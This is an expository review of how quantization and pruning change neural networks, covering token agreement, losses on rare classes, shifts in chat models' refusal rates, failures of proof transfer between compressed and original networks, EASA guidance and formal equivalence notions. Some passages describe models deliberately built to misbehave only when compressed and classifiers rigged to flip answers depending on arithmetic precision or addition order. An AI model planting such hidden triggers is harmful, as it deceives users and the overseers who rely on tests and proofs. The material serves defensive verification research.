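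The share of most probable tokens that changed was almost equal to the total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' probabilities for the next token. The median ratio between them was 1.05. If the total variation averages 0.03, for example, about 3% of the most probable tokens change. The relation held for rounding, pruning, layer removal and random noise, so the number of changed tokens depended almost entirely on how far the probabilities moved. Even the mild quantization in *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026), which averaged 5.7 bits per weight, changed some tokens, though agreement was above 96%.

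When a model generates text, each token becomes part of its input, so one changed token can alter everything after it. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, studied three chat models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. For two of the models, generating 100 replies a second time from the same weights gave identical text every time. The 8-bit copies reproduced only 7% to 35% of the original replies word for word. The verdict on whether a reply complied with a harmful request changed for 3.0% to 10.1% of the prompts, but the overall compliance rate moved by at most 1.2 percentage points. Kaya therefore looks for effects in the compliance rate rather than in changed verdicts on single prompts, and compares any shift in the rate with the shift in the 8-bit copy.

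### Losses fall on rare and difficult cases

Average accuracy gives every test example the same weight, so a model can misclassify almost every example in a small class with little effect on the average. Khalid, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability*, pruned classifiers for chest X-rays and skin lesions. The X-ray training set has 44,625 images with no finding but only 88 of the rarest condition, air in the space between the lungs. They tested two architectures and four pruning methods at twenty levels, from no pruning to the removal of 95% of the weights, with three random seeds each, for a total of 960 configurations.

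Rarer classes generally lost performance earlier and lost more of it. For each class, the researchers recorded the first pruning level at which its average precision, a measure suited to rare classes, had fallen by at least 20%. Common classes tended to tolerate more pruning under all four methods, though how strongly this held varied. Two of the methods trained the network after choosing which weights to remove, so further training does not eliminate the pattern. Because the methods differ in both their training and their rules for choosing weights, it is hard to say which rule is better.

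The evidence on rare classes is weaker for quantization. Quantizing the 120-class plant-health model in *CropCop* (2026) lowered its accuracy by 0.049 points, while classes with fewer than 100 training examples lost an average of 2.56 points on a score that combines precision and recall. But several classes had only 7 to 30 test images, so a few changed predictions could produce losses of this size.

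In the best-known early study, *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019), Hooker, Courville and colleagues trained 30 networks for each version of an ImageNet classifier, which sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. The third column of the table counts the classes whose accuracy changed by significantly more or less than the average. The last column counts the test images, out of 50,000, on which the most common prediction of the 30 compressed networks differed from that of the 30 originals.

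| Version | Accuracy | Classes affected | Images affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.68% | – | – |
| 50% of weights pruned | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 90% of weights pruned | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |
| 16-bit numbers | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |
| 8-bit integers throughout | 76.46% | 119 | 2,093 |

The threshold for significance was 5%, so about 50 of the 1,000 classes would pass it by chance. The 58 that passed with 16-bit numbers are therefore not evidence of real damage, but the 637 at 90% pruning clearly are. The affected images were also harder to classify even before compression. The uncompressed networks classified only 39.81% of a sample of them correctly, and people who inspected such images judged the official label wrong or inadequate for 20% of them, compared with 9% of the others.

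The uneven losses caused by pruning can sometimes be avoided. *Input-Layer Starvation* (2026) describes small networks that detect intrusions in internet-connected devices. Most of the damage to particular classes came from pruning layer by layer, and a different pruning method could remove that part, though a smaller loss remained.

Pruning damages some abilities of a language model before others. Zhang and Lange (2026), in *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?*, pruned and then fine-tuned four models that turn requests into commands for household devices, and tested them on more than 19,500 examples. The models lost the details of a command before its general intent. The standard dense models tolerated only a little pruning before their performance dropped sharply. The pruned models in *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) could still pick the right answer from a list but failed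 to produce it when asked directly, so a multiple-choice test would have missed the loss.

### Safety behaviour can shift in either direction

Chat models are trained to refuse harmful requests, but tests of general ability do not measure whether they still do so after compression. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, measured text quality and refusal rate for 51 combinations of language model and number format. In nine of them, quality fell by at most two points or improved, while the refusal rate dropped by 12 to 68 points. Seven of the nine used the 4-bit methods AWQ or GPTQ, and none used Q4_K_M, another common 4-bit format. The models had at most about 7 billion parameters, and other language models judged the replies. A second judge agreed with the first on 89.9% of the items it relabelled, and all nine cases remained after the relabelling.

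Quantization can also increase refusal. In Kaya's study, the 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of a set of harmful requests, compared with 45.0% for the original. It also refused more harmless requests, so it had not become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. In a different test, the 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B gave harmful replies more often than the original, 24.2% compared with 18.0%. The third model showed no significant shift.

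Kaya shuffled the rounding errors or replaced them with random noise to test whether any disturbance of the same size would have had these effects. The average effect was then close to zero. Reversing the sign of the real errors reversed the direction of the shift. Almeida Felicio's result concerns how many tokens change, which depends mostly on the size of the disturbance. Whether a model becomes more or less compliant depends on the particular rounding, so a test of one 4-bit copy gives little evidence about a copy made with another method.

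In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (2025), Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues had five linguists rate Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's answers to 1,067 questions. The linguists rated 7.4% of the answers unsafe at full precision, 7.8% with a 4-bit method and 13.5% with a 2-bit one. The researchers also used an automated judge to compare methods across models, and the 4-bit method that preserved Llama's safety best did worst on Mistral-7B.

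The models in *QuantiBias* (2026) kept refusing harmful requests at low precision, but their open-ended answers became more biased. The paper's explanation resembles the one for reward models. Training reinforces refusals directly, so the model scores refusing well above the alternatives, and small errors rarely close the gap. In open-ended answers, the competing continuations have closer scores. This explanation fits the measurements but has not been proved, and Kadadekar's nine cases show that refusal is not always so robust.

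Pruning entire layers had larger effects. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026), it reduced the share of unsafe prompts that small language models refused from 66–97% to 29–51%. How the pruned models behaved after retraining depended heavily on the data used. The original Qwen model refused 97% of unsafe prompts and 51% of harmless ones, and retraining on a mixture that included safety examples reproduced this behaviour. A version retrained without safety examples refused 50% of unsafe prompts and 6% of harmless ones.

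Researchers have also shown that a model can behave well at full precision and badly once compressed, so the difference can be deliberate.

### What lossy compression is good for

People accept these changes because the smaller network needs less memory, energy and time per answer. A 4-bit copy is about a quarter of the size of a 16-bit original, which can determine whether a chat model runs on a phone or laptop. Reward models have to score many candidate answers for every question, so a smaller one saves time and energy on each score.

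Compression meant to leave a network's outputs unchanged removes much less of the network than compression that allows some loss. Hooker and colleagues removed 90% of the weights of their ImageNet networks and lost four points of accuracy. Gokulanathan and colleagues instead used a verifier to find and delete neurons that are zero for every input. In the 45 ACAS Xu networks, random tests left 1,069 candidates, and the verifier confirmed 535 of them, or 4% of all neurons. Another 519 queries timed out after four hours each. Because the verifier could not express "not zero", it checked whether each neuron could reach 0.01, so the proofs show only that the confirmed neurons stay below 0.01.

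The word "lossy" comes from file compression, where a ZIP archive restores every bit of the original but a lossy format such as JPEG discards detail that viewers seldom notice. People don't consider JPEG defective for this, and a 4-bit chat model on a phone is likewise a reasonable product if its developer has tested the 4-bit copy itself, including its refusals and the rare cases that matter to its users.

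## Why a proof about a pruned network does not hold for its original

Suppose a developer prunes N, proves a property of the smaller network N′, and then claims the property for N, which stays in use. The claim rests on this argument:

1. N′(x) ≤ c for every x in the region. A verifier proved this.
2. N′(x) = N(x) for every x in the data set D. The developer tested this.
3. Therefore N(x) ≤ c for every x in the region.

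Premise 2 is stronger than what usually holds, since most pruned networks match their originals only approximately, even on D. The conclusion doesn't follow even with this assumption. If an input x is in the region but not in D, premise 1 limits N′(x), but premise 2 does not apply, so N(x) could be anything. For inputs in D, the premises do imply N(x) ≤ c, but the developer already knew those outputs from running N on D to check premise 2, so the proof about N′ adds nothing to what the tests showed about N.

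### A counterexample with two neurons

Take N(x) = ReLU(x) + 5·ReLU(x − 0.9) again, on inputs from 0 to 1. Suppose every input in D is below 0.9. A pruning method that removes inactive neurons will then delete the second one, leaving N′(x) = ReLU(x). The two networks agree exactly on D, so retraining N′ to match N on D would change nothing.

N′ never exceeds 1 on the region, so a verifier can easily prove that its output never exceeds 1.2. The original network violates this bound, since N(1) = 1.5. This can happen even if the developer draws the inputs in D uniformly from the region, because twenty such inputs all fall below 0.9 about 12% of the time.

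A pruned network can also violate a property that its original satisfies. The network ReLU(x) − 5·ReLU(x − 0.9) rises to 0.9 and then falls to 0.5 at x = 1, so its output never exceeds 0.95. Deleting the second neuron gives ReLU(x) again, which reaches 1 and violates this property. A developer who treated the violation as evidence against the original would reject a network that satisfies the property. This mistake is easy to catch by running the original on the violating input, as with any spurious counterexample, whereas a wrongly transferred proof provides no input to test.

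Proofs of upper limits do carry over, though, when the deleted term can only lower the output. The term −5·ReLU(x − 0.9) is never positive, so removing it can only raise the output, and ReLU(x) is an over-approximation of the original. Liu and colleagues' Freeze operation does the same thing when it replaces an output-lowering neuron with its lower bound, here zero. Ordinary pruning rules don't check whether a neuron raises or lowers the output, and a network of realistic size will lose neurons of both kinds. Usually, neither network is then an over-approximation of the other. Where one is, the transfer is valid because that inequality can be proved, regardless of whether the networks agree on D.

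### Arguments for trusting the transfer anyway

**The accuracy is unchanged.** In the example, the two networks give identical outputs on D, so accuracy and every other score computed from those outputs are identical too. A larger test set can reveal the difference only if it includes inputs above 0.9. Real networks with equal accuracy can also give different answers on the test set, as the reward models above do.

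To delete a neuron safely, the developer needs a proof that it cannot fire anywhere in the region, not just that it never fired on D. That proof would be trivial if the region ended at 0.8, but the region ends at 1, and the neuron can fire within it. For larger networks, it is often unknown whether a neuron can fire in the region, as it was for nearly half of the candidate neurons that Gokulanathan and colleagues checked.

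**Removing small weights can still change the output.** Magnitude pruning deletes the weights closest to zero, and how far this can move the output depends on the layers that follow. The norm of a weight matrix W, written ‖W‖, is the largest factor by which multiplying by W can lengthen a vector. Suppose pruning removes weights from the first layer only, and let Δ be the matrix of removed weights.

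1. For an input x, the sums in the first layer change by Δx, a vector of length at most ‖Δ‖·‖x‖.
2. ReLU never widens a difference. If two numbers are d apart, their ReLU values are at most d apart.
3. Each later layer multiplies the difference by at most the norm of its weight matrix. Both networks add the same biases there, so these cancel.

With k later layers, this gives

‖N(x) − N′(x)‖ ≤ ‖Δ‖ · ‖x‖ · ‖W₁‖ · … · ‖Wₖ‖.

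If the removed weights have norm 0.01, the input has length 1 and five later layers each have norm 3, the bound is 0.01 × 3⁵ = 2.43. Pruning can change the output by this much. A network with one neuron per layer, a first weight of 0.01, five later weights of 3 and no biases outputs 2.43x for x from 0 to 1. After pruning deletes the 0.01, by far the smallest weight, it outputs 0 everywhere.

The assumption that the input has length 1 is also mild, since a 32 by 32 colour image with values between 0 and 1 can have a length of about 55. The individual weights can be much smaller than 0.01, because a 100 by 100 block of weights that all equal 0.0001 has norm 0.01.

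Any test would expose the damage in the one-neuron-per-layer network, since its output drops to zero. But a tiny weight can also matter only on inputs that D lacks. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the function unchanged. So

5·ReLU(x − 0.9) = 500·ReLU(0.01x − 0.009),

and we can rewrite the example network so that the second neuron has an incoming weight of 0.01, the smallest in the network. Deleting this weight leaves 500·ReLU(−0.009), which is zero, and N′ is ReLU(x) once more. The size of a weight depends partly on how the network happens to split a factor between two layers, so it is weak evidence about the effect of deleting it.

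The norm bound is a sound but crude discrepancy bound, meaning a proved upper limit on how far apart the outputs of two networks can be anywhere in the region. If the proof about N′ leaves a margin wider than such a bound, the proof also holds for the original. But the norm bound tends to be too large. For the rewritten example it is about 5, although the two networks differ by at most 0.5. It also grows exponentially with depth if the norms are above 1. With norms of 0.5, the same five layers would shrink a difference of 0.01 to about 0.0003. Retraining increases the bound further, because it changes the weights in every layer and each layer then adds a term.

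**Random tests agree.** With one input, a few dozen random tests would probably find the region above 0.9. The chance falls quickly as the number of inputs grows. Consider

N(x₁, …, x₁₀) = ReLU(x₁) + 5·ReLU(x₁ + … + x₁₀ − 9.9),

with every input between 0 and 1. The second neuron fires only when the sum exceeds 9.9, and that requires all ten inputs to exceed 0.9. A uniform random sample meets this requirement with probability 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. The chance that any of 10,000 samples meets it is about one in a million, and a tester would need roughly seven billion samples for an even chance. The pruned network ReLU(x₁) never exceeds 1, but the original reaches 1.5 when all inputs are 1. Its second neuron fires on only a small part of the region where all ten inputs exceed 0.9, so the true odds of catching it are lower still.

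If the pruned network and its original agree on 10,000 randomly drawn inputs, then with 95% confidence they disagree on less than 0.03% of inputs drawn the same way. But a property must hold for every input it covers, and someone who wants to make the network fail won't pick inputs at random.

A directed search, which repeatedly changes the input in the direction that increases some quantity, is much better than random testing at finding high outputs, but it does less well at finding inputs where N and N′ disagree. Here the networks differ by 5·ReLU(x₁ + … + x₁₀ − 9.9), which is zero wherever the neuron is off, so a search that starts there has no direction to follow.

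### From the original to the compressed network

Many developers instead verify N, compress it, install N′ and hope that the proof still applies. The mirror network shows that it may not. A proof that ReLU(x) − 5·ReLU(x − 0.9) stays below 0.95 is correct, but the pruned version reaches 1.

Quantization keeps every neuron and changes each number only slightly, but a property can still hold for the original network and fail for the quantized one, or the reverse. Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2020) found this in *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?*, which studied networks that run on fixed-point arithmetic, where every number is a multiple of a fixed step. The step is 1/2 with one fractional bit, 1/4 with two and 1/8 with three, but adding bits doesn't necessarily help.

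Rounding a single number shows why a proof about a pruned network does not hold for its original. The number 5/16 rounds to 1/2 with one fractional bit, to 1/4 with two, and to 3/8 with three, where it is halfway between two steps and rounds up. The property "the value is at least 0.3" holds for the exact number and with one or three fractional bits, but fails with two.

Giacobbe and colleagues built a classifier with four hidden neurons that can lose robustness and regain it as fractional bits are added. One fractional bit stores all its weights exactly, so the differences come only from rounding during the computation. Around one input, the versions with one and three fractional bits are robust, but an attacker can fool the version with two. Around another input, only the version with two is robust.

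They then tested an 890-neuron network trained on handwritten digits. For each image, the complete verifier Reluplex checked whether the original network, treated as a function of real numbers, was robust to small pixel changes. Their own method checked the quantized versions, following the integer arithmetic bit by bit. The table covers the 244 images for which every run finished. The original classified 94.7% of them correctly.

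| Total bits | Accuracy | Original robust, quantized version not | Quantized version robust, original not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 73.4% | 25.0% | 3.3% |
| 7 | 91.8% | 6.6% | 1.6% |
| 8 | 92.2% | 2.9% | 0.4% |
| 9 | 94.3% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 95.5% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

The third column counts the images for which a correct proof about the original would not hold for the quantized network. At 6 bits, this is 61 of the 223 images on which the original was robust. That figure overstates the hidden danger, because the 6-bit network also lost 21 points of ordinary accuracy, which anyone who tested it would notice. The 8-bit result is more worrying because accuracy was only 2.5 points below the original's, but the proof still would not hold for seven images. At 9 and 10 bits, it would not hold for one.

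Attacks didn't carry over reliably either. When both networks were vulnerable on the same image, the attack found on the original failed on the quantized version in 1 of 17 cases at 7 bits and 4 of 20 at 10 bits, though these counts are too small to show a trend. Some images were robust at 7 bits but vulnerable at 9 and 10. Giacobbe and colleagues' 2019 version of the paper includes an altered digit that the network classified as a 0 in floating point and at 8 bits, but as a 5 at 7 and 9 bits.

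The same happens with properties other than robustness. Giacobbe and colleagues trained a network to predict students' mathematics scores out of 100 and computed the largest possible difference between the predictions for two students who differ only in gender. At 10 bits it was 15 points. A proof that gender changes the prediction by at most 15 points would therefore hold for the 10-bit network but not for the 6-bit one, where the largest difference was 22. The average test error did not reflect this increase, as it was 4.59 points at 10 bits and 4.46 at 6.

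In this case the bias grew steadily as the bits were reduced, and networks with fewer bits may well tend to be less robust. *QEBVerif* (2022), which computes bounds on the error that quantization introduces, also found signs that larger errors go with lower robustness, though from only 30 verification problems per setting. This tendency might help a developer choose a number format, but it can't replace a proof about a particular network, because individual inputs can be exceptions to it.

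### Why developers don't simply verify the quantized network

Exact verification of a quantized network avoids the need to transfer a proof from another network, but it takes a lot of computation. Giacobbe and colleagues needed a median of 18 minutes per image at 6 bits and almost nine hours at 10 bits. On a larger network with 2,238 neurons, every problem at 7 bits or more exceeded the 16-hour limit. They also tried a faster directed search for attacks, but at 7 bits it missed about one in eight vulnerable images.

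The later paper *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić, 2021) partly explains this difficulty by proving that the exact problem is PSPACE-hard. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains all of NP, and most computer scientists believe that it is larger, so verifying quantized networks is probably harder in the worst case than verifying real-valued ones. But the networks in the proof use numbers whose width in bits grows exponentially with the size of the problem they encode, unlike the numbers in an 8-bit network on a phone.

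Many verifiers also become very inefficient on rounded networks, because they rely on a ReLU having only two straight pieces, and rounding replaces those with a step for every representable value. But Henzinger and colleagues made bit-exact verification up to three orders of magnitude faster by fixing in advance the values that can't vary and using no more bits than each variable needs.

### Proofs about real numbers and programs that round

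The same gap exists for uncompressed networks, because most verifiers assume exact real-number arithmetic, while the installed program rounds to floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits. Henzinger and colleagues therefore argue that a verification problem is incomplete until it specifies the arithmetic as well as the network. They cite earlier work by Jia and Rinard, who found attacks on the floating-point version of a network after a verifier had proved the real-number version robust.

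Rounding also makes the order of additions matter. In the common 64-bit format, 2⁵³ + 1 rounds back to 2⁵³, so computing 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ from left to right gives 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Szász and colleagues put a neuron that computes such a sum into a digit classifier and connected it so that the network classifies normally for one result and wrongly for the other.

One of these networks classified 98.11% of the test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. The accuracy of another depends on the order of additions, which varies with the software, the processor and the number of images processed together. On the same graphics processor with the same software library, it classified 0.11% of the images correctly when it processed them one at a time and 98.11% when it processed them in batches of ten.

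None of the verifiers in the study reliably detected the switch that reacts to precision or the hardest of the switches that react to the order of addition. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic wouldn't help, because the proof would still be about the real-number function. A simple interval analysis is valid for the installed program if the program always adds in the same order and the analysis uses that order and the program's rounding rules. If the order or rounding rules are unknown, the analysis may miss outputs the program can produce, and graphics processors often change the order from run to run.

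How much rounding matters depends on whether someone might have tampered with the network. Szász and colleagues designed their networks to deceive, and a real-number proof gives little protection if someone else supplied the network and might have done the same. For a network trained in good faith, a property that holds with some margin should survive the rounding, but proving this requires a bound on the rounding error in the environment where the network runs. Szász and colleagues do not offer a verifier that solves the problem, and they think any solution will need strong assumptions about the machine. Fixed-point arithmetic may be easier to handle because a developer can bound its rounding errors.

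### Verifying the network that will run

Pruning can still help with verification if the pruned network is the one that will be used. Guidotti, Leofante and colleagues (2020), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, train a network, prune it, retrain it and verify the result. They intend to use that same network, so apart from the rounding, the proof does not have to be transferred to another one.

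They tested this on image classifiers with three hidden layers and gave each of three verifiers ten minutes per problem. The table shows the results for the smaller of their two architectures on handwritten digits. The fourth column is the share of test images on which a quick standard attack failed. The last three columns give the number of problems each verifier finished, out of 19 for Marabou and 20 for the other two.

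| Network | Hidden neurons | Accuracy | Attack failed | Marabou | MIPVerify | ERAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 112 | 98.2% | 32.2% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% of weights removed | 112 | 98.2% | 34.6% | 8 | 5 | 14 |
| A quarter of neurons removed | 83 | 98.2% | 26.4% | 6 | 0 | 7 |
| Half of neurons removed | 55 | 97.5% | 20.4% | 5 | 15 | 17 |
| Three quarters of neurons removed | 27 | 95.1% | 17.0% | 18 | 16 | 20 |

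None of the tools finished any problem on the unpruned network, but with three quarters of the neurons removed, they finished most or all of them. Removing neurons helped more than removing weights in most settings, because a ReLU with fewer incoming weights can usually still switch between active and inactive. When Guidotti and colleagues ran ERAN in a faster mode that only computes bounds, weight pruning usually helped more, cutting the average time from 2.12 seconds to 0.23.

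Verification got easier, but the network lost some robustness. The version with 27 neurons resisted the quick attack on about half as many images as the original did. A finished verification problem may also show only that an attack exists. The loss of robustness is acceptable if the developer knows about it and decides that the smaller network is good enough. But the results can't be assumed to hold for the original, whose robustness was clearly different. The direction of the difference isn't predictable either, since removing weights raised this measure of robustness for all the digit classifiers and lowered it for most of the classifiers trained on pictures of clothing.

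We can't tell from the experiments how often a verdict about the pruned network would have been wrong for the original, because Guidotti and colleagues chose images on which the quick attack either succeeded against every version of the network or failed against every version. In several cases Marabou also stopped immediately and reported that no attack existed, apparently because the many zero weights caused numerical problems. The researchers rightly counted these answers as timeouts rather than as proofs of robustness.

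### What the European aviation regulator asks for

Aviation authorities face this problem because a network for an aircraft is usually trained on one kind of computer and then converted and optimized for another. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguishes the trained model from the inference model, which is the version that runs on board. Under objective IMP-06 in Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper on machine learning, the applicant should verify that any conversion or optimization between the two "has not adversely altered the defined model properties".

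To meet the objective, the applicant first lists the properties that the transformation should preserve. EASA expects specific verification methods, such as formal methods, to be necessary and to take the permitted tolerances into account. Evidence about N therefore covers N′ only after the applicant has shown that the transformation from N to N′ preserved the property.

The introduction to the same part of the paper is less strict. It lists running both models on the same test data and getting the same results as one way to check that the properties survived. This is reasonable for a property such as average accuracy, but for a property that covers a whole region it is the invalid inference from the beginning of this discussion, with the test set as D. The two passages are compatible if the method has to suit the property, but an applicant could easily read the introduction as permission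 to rely on tests alone.

Under objective IMP-07, the applicant identifies the differences between the hardware and software used for training and those used for verification, and assesses whether they could affect the model's behaviour. EASA gives the choice of mathematical library as an example. The objective does not apply if the applicant verifies all the model's properties on the inference model itself, on the platform that will run it. This is the pipeline of Guidotti and colleagues with rounding included. Under IMP-08 to IMP-10, the applicant also measures the inference model's performance on the test data, explains any difference from the trained model, and checks how it copes with sensor noise, corner cases and adverse conditions such as snow or fog. EASA notes that its existing hardware guidance does not cover graphics processors, partly because their behaviour can vary from run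 to run, so guidance for them still has to be written.

None of this is binding yet. In the concept paper, EASA describes what it anticipates asking for and warns that this is not definitive guidance. Under the agency's terms of reference for its rulemaking, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, Issue 02 of the paper is the basis for the future rules. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the agency opened a three-month consultation on its first proposal and planned another for 2026. EASA (2026) also invited comments until 12 August on a proposed Issue 03, which extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and more autonomous systems.

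## What it means for two networks to behave the same

Showing that compression has preserved a network's properties requires defining how closely the two networks must agree. The usual definitions all cover every input in a stated region, but they differ in which part of the output must match. This determines which proofs about the smaller network also hold for the original.

### From equal outputs to equal classes

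Two networks are exactly equal on a region if N′(x) = N(x) for every x in it. Any property of the outputs on that region that holds for one network then holds for the other, even if their weights differ. The example network ReLU(x) + 5·ReLU(x − 0.9) and its pruned version ReLU(x) are exactly equal for x from 0 to 0.8, so a proof about the outputs of either one there covers both. They are not equal for all x from 0 to 1, because their outputs differ when x is above 0.9. Compression seldom achieves exact equality, because changing even one weight usually shifts the output slightly on many inputs.

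ε-equivalence allows a small difference. N and N′ are ε-equivalent if

‖N(x) − N′(x)‖ < ε for every x in the region,

which makes ε a discrepancy bound. Numerical limits then carry over with an allowance: if N′ never exceeds c − ε, N stays below c. For networks with several outputs, the value of ε depends on how one measures the difference. If ten class scores each differ by 0.05, the largest difference is 0.05, the Euclidean length of the difference is about 0.16 and the sum is 0.5. In what follows, ε limits the largest difference in any single score.

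Top-1 equivalence applies to classifiers. It requires N and N′ to give their highest score to the same class for every x in the region, regardless of the size of the scores. Any property that depends only on the chosen class then carries over, including local robustness. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) states the condition in a form that also covers ties: if no class scores higher than class k in N, then no class scores higher than k in N′. A network N′ that gives every class the same score meets this condition for any N, so the definition is informative only where N′ has no ties.

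Neither ε-equivalence nor Top-1 equivalence implies the other. For example, a classifier might give class A a score of x and class B a score of 0.5, for an input x between 0 and 1. It chooses A when x is above 0.5. One compressed version adds 0.05 to B's score, and another multiplies both scores by ten. The table gives the scores of A and B and the chosen class.

| Input | Original | Shifted copy | Scaled copy |
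|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 and 0.5: B | 0.2 and 0.55: B | 2 and 5: B |
| 0.52 | 0.52 and 0.5: A | 0.52 and 0.55: B | 5.2 and 5: A |
| 1 | 1 and 0.5: A | 1 and 0.55: A | 10 and 5: A |

The shifted copy is ε-equivalent to the original for every ε above 0.05, but it chooses a different class when x is between 0.5 and 0.55. A smaller shift would narrow this band but not remove it. The scaled copy always chooses the same class as the original, but their scores differ by 9 at x = 1. The property "the score of A never exceeds 1" holds for the original but not for the scaled copy.

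An ε-bound still guarantees that two networks choose the same class if that class leads by a large enough margin. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) gives the rule for a pruned network whose scores differ from the original's by at most τ. If the pruned network scores the correct class more than 2τ above every rival throughout the neighbourhood of an input, the original is robust there too. The margin must exceed 2τ because the original may score the correct class τ lower and a rival τ higher. If the pruned network scores some rival at least 2τ above the correct class somewhere in the neighbourhood, the original is not robust. Otherwise the rule is inconclusive.

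In the example, τ is 0.05, and the shifted copy gives A a lead of more than 0.1 only when x is above 0.65. The rule therefore does not determine the original's choice for x between 0.5 and 0.65, although the original also chooses A there.

### Relative safety margins

To find out whether a compressed classifier decides less clearly than its original, a developer can compare how far each network scores its chosen class above the others. Baninajjar, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) do this in *Verified Relative Safety Margins for Neural Network Twins* for pairs of networks with the same inputs and classes but different weights or architectures.

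They define a network's safety margin for class c against a rival class j as the probability of c divided by the probability of j. Classifiers usually compute these probabilities with the softmax function, which makes each class's probability proportional to e raised to its score. The safety margin is therefore e raised to the lead of c over j. The relative safety margin of one network with respect to another is the quotient of their safety margins, so

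ln(relative safety margin) = (lead of c over j in the first network) − (lead of c over j in the second).

At x = 1, the scaled copy makes A about 148 times as probable as B, while the original makes it 1.65 times as probable. The relative safety margin of the copy with respect to the original is e^4.5, or about 90. If two networks are ε-equivalent, each lead differs by less than 2ε between them, so the relative safety margin stays between e^(−2ε) and e^(2ε).

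The local version collects the values over all inputs near a given input. If the relative safety margin of N with respect to N′ is at least 1 throughout that neighbourhood, for the correct class against every other class, then N chooses the correct class wherever N′ does, and a robustness proof about N′ also holds for N. This condition is easier to meet than Top-1 equivalence in one respect, because N may be right where N′ is wrong. Carrying a proof from N to N′ requires the same condition with the two networks swapped.

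Baninajjar and colleagues computed sound lower bounds on these margins for correctly classified images among the first 100 in the MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets. Their original networks had seven layers of 200 neurons. A robustness proof carries over from the pruned network to the original if the original has larger margins. The share of images on which this provably held grew as more weights were pruned. Verifying this condition took about 15 seconds for the MNIST networks and 33 seconds for the CIFAR-10 networks when pixels could change by up to 0.001. However, the method still has to analyse the original network, because it analyses both networks together.

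The researchers conclude that pruning and quantization tend to produce weaker decisions, and they dispute earlier findings that compression preserves robustness. The first claim fits their measurements, but margins alone can't show whether compression preserves robustness. The original classifier in the table has much smaller margins than its scaled copy, yet the two choose the same class on every input and are equally robust. If one network has a provably larger margin than another at every input, it is right at least as often, but a smaller margin doesn't show that a network is wrong more often.

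Margins did track robustness in one of their experiments, which compared three MNIST networks with the same architecture, two of them trained on images altered to fool them. With pixel changes up to 0.001, a verifier could prove all three robust on every image. The ordinary network did not have provably larger margins than either specially trained network on any image, though the reverse did occur. With changes up to 0.01, the ordinary network was provably robust on 89% of images and the other two on 99%. Three networks are too few to tell how often margins predict robustness.

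Some weaker notions of equivalence allow violations on a small share of inputs, as in Li and colleagues' probabilistic version of ε-equivalence. Others apply only to inputs that a network classifies with high confidence.

### Why comparing two networks is as hard as verifying one

A solver can check ε-equivalence and Top-1 equivalence in the same way. It receives constraints that describe both networks on a shared input, along with the negation of the equivalence claim, and searches for an input that satisfies them all. If none exists, the networks are equivalent in that sense. The negation for ε-equivalence is "the outputs differ by at least ε", and for Top-1 equivalence it is "the chosen classes differ". *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers* (2022) gives the constraints for both notions.

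This search is NP-complete for either notion, so deciding whether two networks are equivalent is coNP-complete. coNP is the class of problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed counterexample, and the coNP-complete problems are the hardest in that class. An efficient method for any of them would also solve the NP-complete problems efficiently.

For ε-equivalence the proof comes from Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues (2021), in *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks*. They start from an ordinary verification problem, with a network N and a list of linear constraints on its input and output, where the question is whether some input meets all of them. From this they build a second network that computes N(x) + d*(x). The added term works as follows:

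1. Let v be the largest amount by which x or N(x) exceeds the limit of any constraint. It is zero or negative exactly when all the constraints hold.
2. The network computes d_max = max(0, v + ε). Taking the largest of several numbers requires only a few ReLUs per number.
3. It then computes d* = max(0, 2ε − d_max).

If all the constraints hold, d_max is at most ε and d* is at least ε. If any constraint fails, d_max is above ε and d* is below ε. The two networks therefore differ by at least ε exactly at the inputs that solve the verification problem, so proving them ε-equivalent proves that no solution exists.

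For the example network, suppose ε is 0.1, the region is 0 to 1, and the question is whether the output can reach 1.2. The constraint is 1.2 − N(x) ≤ 0, so v = 1.2 − N(x). At x = 1, where N(x) = 1.5, v is −0.3, d_max is 0 and d* is 0.2, so the networks are not 0.1-equivalent. If the question is instead whether the output can reach 1.6, v is never below 0.1, d* is always 0, and the two networks agree everywhere.

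The added term never exceeds 2ε, so the two networks in this construction are within 2ε of each other, but proving that they are within ε is hard. A loose bound on the difference may therefore be easy to get while a tighter one requires an exponential search, even when the two networks compute nearly the same function.

The proof must also show that a computer can check a counterexample quickly. Teuber and colleagues originally proposed checking the violating input itself, but an input is a list of real numbers, and their argument set no limit on how many digits those numbers might need. The 2024 paper fixes this by using the on/off patterns of both networks as the certificate, as Sälzer and Lange do for a single network.

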